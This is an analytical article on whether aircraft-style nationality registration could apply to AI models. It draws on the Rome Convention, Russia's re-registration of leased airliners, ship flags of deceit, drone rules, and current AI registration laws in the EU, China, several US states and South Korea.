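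People on the ground have no ticket and may never have heard of the airline, so the aircraft's mark may be their only lead. The Rome Convention, formally the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), was written for them. It applies when an aircraft registered in one member state causes damage in another. Registration matters only in deciding whether the treaty applies, and the operator is liable for the damage. A victim has to prove that an aircraft in flight, or something that fell from it, caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

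The Rome Convention also gives the register a legal effect that it lacks under the Montreal Convention, by presuming that the registered owner was the operator. To rebut this presumption, the owner must prove that someone else was the operator and, as far as the court's procedure allows, try to bring that party into the case. The job of tracing a chain of leases therefore falls to the owner, who knows who rented the aircraft, rather than to the victim.

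In exchange for this easy route, operators got a cap on what they owe for one incident, based on the aircraft's weight. The original text also limits the amount for each person killed or injured to 500,000 gold francs, equivalent to about 29.5 kilograms of pure gold. The cap does not apply if the victim proves that the operator or its staff meant to cause the damage. A state may require foreign aircraft to have insurance up to the limits. Under the 1952 text, it could demand an insurance certificate with official confirmation, from either the State of Registry or the insurer's own country, that the insurer was sound. Giving this confirmation is the State of Registry's closest involvement in compensation, and a protocol in force since 2002 dropped the certificate for the states that joined it.

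Few states are party to the Rome Convention, which covers damage to people on the ground. ICAO listed 51 parties in 2022, about a third as many as the Montreal Convention had. Elsewhere, victims must rely on national law, which may require proof of fault and may not presume anything about the registered owner. The victims who most need the register to find a defendant are therefore covered by the treaty with fewer parties. The aircraft precedent gives little support to the hope that a country mark on an AI model would make that country pay for the harm the model does.

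A hypothetical case involving three states party to the Rome Convention shows how the mark can help a claimant. Suppose that a cargo aircraft with the Belgian mark OO is landing at São Paulo when a panel falls off and goes through the roof of a workshop. A leasing company in Brussels owns the aircraft, and an Argentine cargo airline has it on a ten-year lease. The workshop's owner doesn't know about either company. She has only the fallen panel and a neighbour's photograph showing the letters on the fuselage.

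The letters identify Belgium and one entry on its register, which names the leasing company. If the public cannot search the register, Brazil's aviation authority can ask Belgium for the details. Brazilian inspectors can check the aircraft for a missing panel at the airport, and the operator's certificate on board identifies the airline and the state that supervises it. The workshop owner sues the leasing company in Brazil, where the damage happened. If she neither sues nor gives notice of her claim within six months, she can claim only from what is left after earlier claimants are paid. The leasing company produces the lease and brings the airline into the case. If the airline loses and does not pay, she can ask an Argentine court to enforce the judgment, though the airline's insurer may have paid by then.

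## Where does aircraft registration break down?

A nationality mark reliably shows which state supervises an aircraft only if three conditions hold. The aircraft must be a single object, in one place at a time. Only one state's register can count as valid for it. Other states must be willing to refuse entry to an aircraft without valid papers, because ICAO cannot do that for them. In 2022 Russia put hundreds of airliners on its own register while they were still on Bermuda's or Ireland's, which tested the last two conditions harder than anything since 1944.

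### Two marks on one airliner

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines leased most of their jets, often from foreign companies that wanted them registered outside Russia. The McGill University commentary by Wedenig and Hanley attributes this to Russia's practice of registering aircraft in the operator's name, which might make it hard for an owner to get a jet off the register if the airline stopped paying. Bermuda was the most popular alternative. Its premier said Russian operators used 740 of the roughly 900 aircraft on the island's register, according to The Royal Gazette's *Russia moves Bermudian-registered aircraft to domestic listing in bid to dodge sanctions*.

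Western sanctions then cut the airlines off from spare parts and technical support. Bermuda and Ireland, which had kept responsibility for certifying airworthiness, could no longer do so and suspended the aircraft's certificates. *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority [BCAA], 2022) explains that up-to-date airworthiness data had stopped reaching the aircraft. The BCAA suspended some certificates individually from 2 March and all the rest late on 12 March. According to the BCAA, this legally grounded the Bermuda-registered aircraft of 30 Russian operators.

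Russia responded with a law of 14 March that let its airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register. Decree 411, which set out the details, took effect on 23 March. According to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022), the decree covered aircraft leased from companies in "unfriendly" countries and required no evidence that the previous register had removed them. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that the purpose was to stop the aircraft from going back. Without them, he said, "Russia would remain without aviation".

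Bermuda and Ireland replied that they would remove an aircraft from their registers only if its owner asked and any registered lender's claim had been cleared. Most foreign owners wanted their aircraft back and had no reason to ask, so the old entries stayed. One Ural Airlines A321, serial number 10632, is registered as VP-BFM in Bermuda and RA-73800 in Russia. Both marks still appear in BCAA's *Bermuda Aircraft Registry* (2026), a list of Russian-operated aircraft dated 3 September, with the Russian marks labelled "purported" in the column heading.

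Russia had a legal argument, though not a strong one. Its aviation regulator maintained that the re-registrations followed Russian law and pointed to ICAO standards that allow transfers, FlightGlobal reported. In *Unlawful Seizure*, the lawyer Ormsbee (2023) outlines how the argument might work. Article 19 leaves transfers of registration to national law, so Russia could say that it had transferred the registration rather than created a second one.

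In *Air One Helicopters v. FAA*, a US appeals court held that the FAA should have registered a helicopter that was still on Spain's register. Spain required proof that a company's claim on the helicopter had been discharged, but the company no longer existed, so nobody could provide it. The court decided that the Spanish registration was no longer "valid".

Ormsbee considers that case an anomaly and rejects the transfer argument, because in practice states coordinate transfers and the old state of registry agrees to release the aircraft. If a new registration could displace an old one without that consent, any state could give its own nationality to any aircraft it got hold of. This seems right, but the objection depends on settled practice and the treaty's purpose, since the text does not say how a transfer must happen.

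ICAO acted quickly for a UN agency. On 18 March it gave member states access to a list of aircraft with suspended certificates, and ten days later it asked Russia how it had made sure that other states had removed the aircraft from their registers. Russia sent no evidence. ICAO recorded a significant safety concern on 15 June, and a week later a majority of its Council found that Russia had breached the Convention, including the rules on single registration and on certificates of airworthiness. These steps removed no aircraft from the Russian register and could not stop domestic flights, which the Convention's rules on marks and certificates do not cover.

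The practical effect therefore depended on the countries where the aircraft tried to land. Some let them in. The evidence that 19 Council members submitted to ICAO includes flights by VP-BFM to Kyrgyzstan in April 2022 and Tajikistan in May. (Ormsbee treats an Aeroflot flight to Sri Lanka as the first blatant violation, but that aircraft flew back to Moscow in June, well after Ural Airlines had begun using aircraft with suspended certificates on Central Asian routes.)

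However, Ormsbee reports that Turkey and China excluded the double-registered aircraft, and that the Turkish ban added up to half an hour to some flights to Egypt. About six months after the sanctions began, almost all the foreign airports still open to Russian airlines, apart from some in Central Asia, were turning such aircraft away, according to CFTS's *Russia manages to remove 200 aircraft from Bermuda registry*. Turkey and China had not joined the Western sanctions, which suggests that they acted at least partly because of the rule against dual registration, although fear of American penalties may have contributed.

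### How many aircraft?

Published figures for the affair differ by a factor of more than three, mainly because they count different things. The low end comes from an early Aviation Week analysis, reported in Broderick's *Russian Leased Aircraft Seizures Top 220*, and the high end comes from Savelyev's statement to parliament.

| Date | Aircraft | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
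| March 2022 | 523 | Aircraft that foreign lessors had rented to Russian operators | The Royal Gazette, citing the consultancy IBA |
| 22 March 2022 | Almost 800 | Aircraft that Savelyev said Russia had transferred so far | ICAO |
| Spring 2022 | More than 220 | Lessor-owned aircraft already re-registered | Broderick |
| Mid-July 2023 | 658 | All foreign aircraft re-registered since early 2022 | FlightGlobal, citing the Russian regulator |
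| September 2023 | More than 350 | Leased aircraft re-registered | Ormsbee |
| September 2026 | 169 | Aircraft on Bermuda's list that also have a Russian mark | BCAA |

Savelyev probably counted every aircraft the decree was meant to cover. According to Meduza's *Russian airlines resolve dual registration issue for over 300 aircraft* (2025), 745 Russian-operated aircraft were on Bermuda's register and 36 on Ireland's when the sanctions began, a total of 781. Figures of around 500 usually describe the foreign-owned fleet at risk, whether or not Russia had re-registered it.

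The regulator counted 658 re-registrations, but not all of those aircraft were on two registers at once. CFTS reports that Russian airlines had got 201 aircraft removed from Bermuda's register within about six months. Foreign lessors owned only about 520 of the 781 aircraft, so many of the 201 may have had Russian owners, who could ask Bermuda to remove them. If the 658 includes those 201, roughly 450 aircraft had two registrations. Ormsbee's figure of "more than 350" is lower, perhaps because it covers only leased aircraft or relies on older data.

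The later numbers are more consistent. Russian airlines lost access to about 80 aircraft, which left 665 on Bermuda's register, and Meduza reports that the airlines had removed 365 of these by January 2025. Another 43 of the remaining 300 came off during 2025, according to www1.ru's *Russian airlines removed 43 aircraft from the Bermuda registry in 2025*, so 257 were left in December. BCAA's list of September 2026 has 251 aircraft, 169 of which also have a Russian mark. More than 60% of the 665 have therefore left Bermuda's register properly, but removals had almost stopped by 2026.

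Most of the recent cases were resolved by paying the foreign owner. An insurer pays an agreed sum, the owner drops its claims and gives up title, and Bermuda can then remove the aircraft from its register. Aeroflot completed 33 of these settlements in the first eleven months of 2025, while its rival S7 had no aircraft removed that year. Foreign airports that turned away double-registered jets gave Russian airlines a commercial reason to pay for settlements, because a settled aircraft can fly abroad again. That reason is much weaker for an aircraft that never leaves Russia, and its two marks can coexist for years.

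### Flags of convenience

Bermuda's Russian business was not a flag of convenience as ICAO uses the term, although it looks like one because the aircraft had little to do with the island. *Flags of convenience in civil aviation*, by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a group of trade unions, explains that ICAO reserves the term for registration that exploits a system with little or no oversight, which ICAO says raises serious safety concerns. ICAO does not apply it to registration for tax reasons, where the state of registration and the operator's state generally arrange proper oversight between them. Bermuda grounded most of its own register when it could no longer vouch for the aircraft, and the arrangement collapsed because Russia would not accept the decision.

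Governments have mainly dealt with airlines that register aircraft to escape oversight by controlling access to their airports. The European Union drew up its list of banned airlines partly to stop countries from giving operator certificates to dubious airlines. The United States audits foreign aviation authorities and can refuse or withdraw an airline's permission to fly there if its home authority falls short. Both measures target the certifying state, so an airline gains nothing in those markets by moving its aircraft to a laxer register, though it can still gain if it flies only where nobody checks. According to the ITF, ICAO thought existing measures were enough to minimise the risk, but that it still had to clarify who was accountable for leased aircraft.

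One of the ITF's cases shows how complicated leasing can get. A Boeing 737 with the Slovenian mark S5-ABV belonged to Solinair, a small Slovenian cargo airline with a Turkish parent. It first flew in the colours of a Spanish-owned airline. It then flew under a contract with the South African division of DHL, and a Nigerian airline operated it from Lagos. The ITF relied mainly on secondary sources and did not show that the aircraft was unsafe. Still, an inspector in Lagos would have needed a good deal of correspondence to find out who was supervising it.

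The ITF also objects that ICAO's definition ignores working conditions. Its main example is Norwegian Air Shuttle, which put long-haul aircraft on the Irish register and hired pilots for its Asian routes through an agency in Singapore. The ITF represents transport workers, so it has an interest in this argument. Ireland is a competent safety regulator, but the example shows that an operator can still pick the country most convenient for some other purpose, and the aircraft's nationality mark doesn't show that it has done so.

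### Ships and false flags

Shipping has gone much further in this direction. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) reports that open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, hold more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies, but does not define one. A 1986 treaty was supposed to set standards for registration, including for the link, but it needs 40 states to come into force and had 15 by March 2020, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), ICAO's counterpart for shipping.

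In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea left the genuine link requirement with little force. Guinea had argued that it did not have to recognise the nationality of the *Saiga*, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that country had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal held that the requirement is there to make flag states perform their duties better, and that other states cannot use the lack of a genuine link to challenge a registration.

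Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks a rule about ownership would have been a poor test anyway. Liberia and the Marshall Islands run respected registries with few resources of their own, because a registry can rely on specialist inspection firms and expel substandard ships. The greater danger comes from states that knowingly shelter ships engaged in illegal trade. The trade journal Lloyd's List calls their flags "flags of deceit". The insurer Allianz estimates that the "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers, many of which carry sanctioned oil, has about 600 vessels, or roughly 17% of all tankers. Gabon's registry, run by a company in the United Arab Emirates, attracted so many of them that by 2024 it was the world's fastest-growing by tonnage.

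The article proposes that other states be free to disregard the flag state's exclusive authority over such ships, even when the registration is valid. This is hard to reconcile with the *Saiga* judgment, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must defer to it.

Aviation has less need of such an argument because Article 33 of the Chicago Convention already lets states reject certificates issued below ICAO's minimum standards. Airliners are also easier to check than shadow tankers, since they have to land at airports, where officials can ask for their papers. Shadow tankers typically stay out of foreign internal waters and transfer oil from ship to ship at sea.

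Some ships sail under false flags, claiming the nationality of a state that never granted it or has since withdrawn it. Such a ship is legally stateless, and any country may enforce its laws against it. The IMO counted 529 of these ships in the year to April 2026, and nearly 40 states found that ships had used their flags without consent, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). The data company Windward counted 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, 88% of them linked to Western sanctions, and identified 20 fraudulent registries, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

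The methods are fairly simple. According to the IMO, a ship may keep flying a flag after its registration has ended, or transmit another vessel's identity. Fraudsters also set up convincing fake websites for countries' official registries, and send forged documents to the IMO to obtain genuine identification numbers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, after finding about 73 vessels using its flag fraudulently.

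IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), published in June, recommend that registries demand proof that the previous registry has deleted a ship before they register it permanently. They also recommend that registries check the ship's IMO number, which stays with it for life, and let anyone verify a certificate online. These measures are sensible, and aviation authorities such as Kenya's already require proof of deletion. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a registry that earns its income from dubious ships is unlikely to adopt them.

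### Why small drones are different

A small drone is a physical object in one place, just like an airliner, so it could have its own nationality mark. But drones are cheap and numerous, which makes marking each one difficult. The United States opened online drone registration in December 2015. By February 2016, about 325,000 owners had registered, slightly more than the number of piloted aircraft on the American register, and many of these owners had more than one drone.

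American drone registration rules now depend on what the drone is used for. People who fly only for fun register once and put the same number on every drone they own, and they don't have to register if their drones weigh 250 grams or less. Anyone who flies for business has to register each drone separately, for five dollars. Neither process produces an ordinary American nationality mark, which begins with N. An owner who wants to fly a drone outside American airspace has to use the full aircraft register and display an N mark.

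The European Union's 2019 drone regulation goes further and makes operator registration the norm. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more. They must also register if a lighter drone has a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless it counts as a toy. They register in the country where they live or have their principal place of business, and cannot register in two member states at once. Each operator receives a number that begins with a three-letter code for the country of registration, and this number goes on every drone they fly. The country code is therefore tied to a person or company rather than to a particular drone. To tell apart drones with the same operator, an investigator needs the serial number, which many drones now broadcast in flight.

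Operator registration makes it easy to find a responsible party, but it doesn't record the history of each drone the way an aircraft register does for each aircraft. If a hobbyist sells a drone, the buyer replaces the number with their own, and no official file connects the two owners. Regulators evidently decided that a 300-gram quadcopter does not need such a file. An AI model costs far less to duplicate than a drone, and its copies can run in many countries at once, so in this respect the drone rules are a closer precedent for AI than the marks on airliners. The drone rules also allow exceptions. In the EU, a drone whose design needs certification, such as one built to carry passengers, must have its own register entry and nationality mark like any other aircraft.

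## Where must AI models or their developers already be registered?

Several governments already keep official records of AI models, AI services or the companies behind them. As under the EU's drone rules, a company files once and does not register individual copies of a model. The main schemes in late 2026 are in the European Union, China, three American states and South Korea. Only China's requires a service to show the public a number that can be traced to a model's entry.

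### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for products that companies build with AI. The rules for models apply to anyone who puts one on the EU market, wherever they are based. Some of these models count as having "systemic risk", roughly the potential for very large-scale harm. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

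The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not reported. It must publish a current list of these models while protecting trade secrets. The Act does not specify what an entry must contain or give the model a number to display. A developer that ignores its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

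A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative, which can be a person or a company, checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents, and it keeps copies for ten years. It also deals with the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, alongside the developer or in its place. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The resignation gives the regulator a clear warning but also removes its local contact when it most needs one.

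Many open-weight models are exempt from this duty. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the developer has published the weights and some technical information. It does not apply to models with systemic risk. A smaller Chinese open-weight model can therefore be used across Europe without a representative there to answer the regulator's questions.

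The EU database is a separate register of AI systems used in areas that the Act treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or judging whether someone should get a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must register both itself and the system. Providers must also register systems in these areas that they judge harmless enough to escape the high-risk rules. Public authorities must register their own use of high-risk systems. The public cannot see the entries for policing, migration and border control. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead of the EU database.

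High-risk systems must also carry the CE marking, which is also used on toys and kettles. The provider has to attach it "visibly, legibly and indelibly", a requirement similar to those in Annex 7 to the Chicago Convention. A digital system can show the mark on screen or through a machine-readable code. If an outside body assessed the system, the mark is followed by a number identifying that body. The mark itself means only that the provider declares the system to meet EU requirements, and it does not identify a country. A frontier model does not carry the mark, although a high-risk product built on one does.

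This year's amendments changed the timing of these duties more than their content. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they came into force in July and moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 for many systems, so the database will probably stay fairly empty until then. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), the draft had removed a registration duty, but negotiators restored it in their May deal. Without that change, the database could have been permanently smaller. The amended text keeps the duties to notify the Commission and appoint a representative.

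The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on use, as it does for state aircraft under the Chicago Convention. A developer could therefore notify the Commission of a commercial model, and the same model would fall outside the Act when an army runs it.

### China

China's registration rules first covered algorithms. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company must file within ten working days of launching the service, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology. It submits its name, the algorithm's type and purpose, its own safety assessment and the text it proposes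 to make public.

Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended this filing to services that generate text, voices or images, and to the companies that supply their technology (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The law firm Han Kun (2023) advised clients that a foreign company serving users in China must file on the same terms as a Chinese one.

Generative AI services have a separate filing process under the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC's) *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), interim measures that took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company or university that develops a model but does not offer it to that public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and apply through the provincial office, which passes the application to the national CAC. The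 CAC then publishes the service's filing number. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed goes through a lighter process, called registration, at the local office.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) added 133 services to its filing list in September and October 2026, including three that run on phones, and local offices registered another 224 apps. By 31 October, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

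The same notice requires a generative AI app that is already available to state which filed or registered service it uses, along with the model's name and its filing or launch number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This is the closest thing to a nationality mark that exists for AI. If a homework app in Chengdu gives a child dangerous advice, the child's mother can find the model's name and number on the details page, look them up on the CAC's list, and identify a responsible company in a few minutes without asking an official. The first list, published in April 2024, gave each model's name, the organisation that filed it, the territory and the number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024).

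The Chinese number is more informative than an aircraft's mark in one respect. If the homework app runs on another company's model, the notice identifies that model, so it shows a little of the app's lineage as well as a responsible party.

But the number does not indicate nationality. The territory on the list appears to be the part of China whose office handled the filing, and the list can include foreign brands. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November report that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed its filing for tablets and laptops. The display requirement also applies to the app. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights and a Brazilian company downloads them, the files need not contain the number, and these rules do not require the company to show it to customers in Brazil.

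If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend its service. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That total covers violations in general, so it doesn't show how many products were missing numbers.

A development zone in Beijing also pays up to half of what local organisations spend on adopting AI models, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, but only if the model service has been filed with the CAC, according to Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026). This gives customers a reason to check the filing number, which may improve compliance more than the small chance that an inspector will check it.

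### New York, California and Illinois

The United States has no national register of AI models, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI briefly created something like one. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover training plans, safety test results and, as a review by Convergence Analysis (2024) noted, who owned and possessed the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states have since written their own rules.

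Of the three state laws, only New York's is built around registration. The governor signed the final version of its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains who must register. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such a model must register if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

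The entry is for the company. Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage the gravest risks. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish reports on their models and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. These incidents include injuries caused by a developer losing control of a model or by the theft of its weights. The incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so a person harmed by a model would have no right to see what the developer told the state.

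Fines under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general set up the enforcement unit in November. The law covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. This requirement does little to limit the law's reach over models available on the internet.

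California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to register. Its heaviest duties apply to developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold as New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), and it also requires published safety frameworks. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, compared with three in New York. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

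Illinois's SB 315, which starts in 2027, resembles the other two laws but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of the American laws, this requirement is the closest to a State of Registry's duty to inspect, although private auditors will carry out the inspections.

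The three states don't automatically see each other's files. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports between states through a secure platform that financial regulators already run. Aviation authorities, by contrast, must already answer each other's questions under Article 21 of the Chicago Convention.

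### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes large foreign AI companies appoint a local representative. A company with no address or place of business in the country has to do this if it meets any one of three tests, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists:

- total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
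- more than a million daily users in Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year.

The US International Trade Administration says a company may also need a representative if the science ministry has fined it for defying an order to suspend or correct a service. The company must appoint the representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry, according to a Chambers guide. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports.

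The duty is clear enough, but the maximum fine for ignoring it is 30 million won (about $21,000), or 0.003% of a year's revenue for a company that only just passes the first test. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that the ministry planned to impose no fines for at least the first year. The ministry's main leverage is its power to suspend a service that threatens safety. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes the thresholds for shielding all but the largest foreign companies. They do, but the rule is meant to give the ministry a contact for services such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't need to cover every small developer.

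### One model on several registers

| Scheme | What the duty attaches to | Trigger | What the public can see | Number to display | If the company fails to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Model and its developer | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | List of models | None | Commission can list the model itself; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
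| EU, high-risk database | AI system and its provider | Use in a listed area; most duties start in 2027 or 2028 | Most entries, but not those for policing or borders | CE marking, with the assessor's number if there was one | Fines, once the duties apply |
| China | Service or app | Offered to the public in mainland China and able to influence opinion | Lists of services, with company and number | Model name and filing or launch number | Order to correct or suspend the service |
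| New York, from January 2027 | Company | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Safety frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports | None | Fines of $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California and Illinois | Company | Large frontier developer | Safety frameworks | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| South Korea | Foreign company, through its representative | Revenue or number of users | No public entry required; the company reports to the ministry | None | Fine of up to 30 million won |

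These triggers differ, so a developer may have obligations in one jurisdiction but not in another. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, but its model falls below New York's threshold for a frontier model. A large company with a modest model and a popular chatbot might have to appoint a representative in South Korea and make a filing in China without having to file anything in New York.

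An imaginary Canadian developer with annual revenue of $800 million trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell access to it everywhere. It notifies the European Commission and appoints a representative, perhaps in Dublin, for all 27 EU countries. It registers the company in New York, publishes the framework that California also requires, and sends the name of a second representative to the ministry in Seoul. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must also file in China and display the filing number.

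All of these entries are valid at the same time, whereas an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once. None of the AI schemes accepts an entry on another country's register in place of its own, and there is no equivalent of the Chicago Convention's rule on recognising other states' certificates. The representative in Dublin has no standing in Korea, and the European list does not have to change if Korea suspends the service.

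In this example, Canada appears only as the developer's address. None of the four registers requires the Canadian government to inspect the model, vouch for it or answer questions about it. Moving the developer's headquarters to Singapore would not affect its registrations, as long as its representatives and filings stayed in order. The existing schemes are more like the permission an airline needs from every country it flies to than like an aircraft's national registration. Each gives one government a company or representative to hold to account in its own market. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers that would at least be compatible with international standards, but no government has yet agreed to rely on another's register.

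## What makes a model American, Chinese or European?

The registers now in force only have to identify a company that can be held accountable, so the developer's address is usually enough. A government that wants to keep out models from certain countries has to decide what makes a model foreign. American lawmakers and officials have used several definitions since 2025, and the same model can be foreign under some but not others.

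### Five tests on one model

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Anysphere sold Composer 2, Cursor's main model, under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi only after an independent developer identified the base model. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere. There are at least five ways to decide where Composer 2 comes from.

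| Test | Question | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | In which country is the developer a registered company? | United States |
| Control | Who owns the developer or can give it orders? | United States, through SpaceX |
| Place of training | Where were the computers? | Unclear, since two companies each did part of the training |
| Base model | Whose weights did the developer start from? | China |
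| Data and teachers | Whose data and whose models' outputs went into the training? | Unclear, and probably mixed |

Incorporation is the easiest test to check, because companies have to register somewhere, but a developer can pass it by setting up a company in the right country. Control is harder to hide behind a new address. It can also change while the model stays the same. If a Chinese company had bought Anysphere instead of SpaceX, Composer 2 would have become Chinese under this test without a change to a single weight. (The 1919 Paris treaty used both tests for aircraft, and its members later gave them up.)

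The place of training is a poor guide to a model's nationality. While a carmaker needs a factory and a local workforce, an AI developer can rent chips in a third country for a few months and then leave. There seems little reason to count a model as Malaysian because a Chinese company trained it in a Malaysian data centre.

Unlike the first three tests, the base-model test accounts for the possibility that much of what Composer 2 can do comes from Kimi. Its weakness is that it has no obvious stopping point. A developer could retrain a Chinese model so heavily that little of the original behaviour survives, and the result would still count as Chinese.

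Tests based on training data and teacher models produce the strangest results, because many leading models would have two nationalities. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). If the accusation is right, a strict teacher test would make Kimi K3 partly American. This does not settle the ancestry of Composer 2, which came out before K3. China's commerce ministry has made the reverse complaint about American companies. American data-labelling firms reportedly earn about $500 million a year from selling training data to Chinese laboratories (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

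### What the defence act bans

The clearest American rule is also the narrowest. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. The text appears in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Contractors may not use covered AI to carry out a defence contract, though the section does not stop them from using it for other customers. The definition has two parts:

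- any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek;
- any AI or successor AI developed by High Flyer, which is DeepSeek's parent company, by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or by an entity in which High Flyer directly or indirectly holds at least 20%.

Any amount of funding from High Flyer seems to be enough for a developer to be covered, so the 20% threshold matters mainly where High Flyer bought shares from another investor and the developer never received the money. A start-up in Ohio that trained its own model from scratch would be covered if High Flyer had funded it.

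The Act doesn't define "successor", and *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Freshfields, warns that the word raises complex questions. Suppose an American company downloads DeepSeek's weights, retrains them to remove Chinese censorship and publishes the result. On a grammatical reading, a successor must itself be "developed by" DeepSeek, so the Act wouldn't cover the American version. But that reading makes "successor" redundant, because the Act already covers DeepSeek's later models as AI developed by DeepSeek. Courts usually try to avoid such readings, which gives the government an argument that derivative models count too.

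A second part of section 1532 is much broader, but it bans nothing by itself. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that produces or provides AI models or applications and meets any of three conditions:

1. It is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of companies tied to China's military.
2. It is domiciled in a covered nation. Freshfields lists these as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
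3. The Secretary finds that a covered nation owns, controls or influences it and that no safeguards offset this.

The Secretary must "consider issuing" guidance to remove models from such companies if they pose a risk to national security, but may decide not to issue it. Some summaries miss this. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as prohibiting systems from covered nations in general, and Freshfields merges the two definitions into one. A contractor who relied on either would think every Chinese model was already banned.

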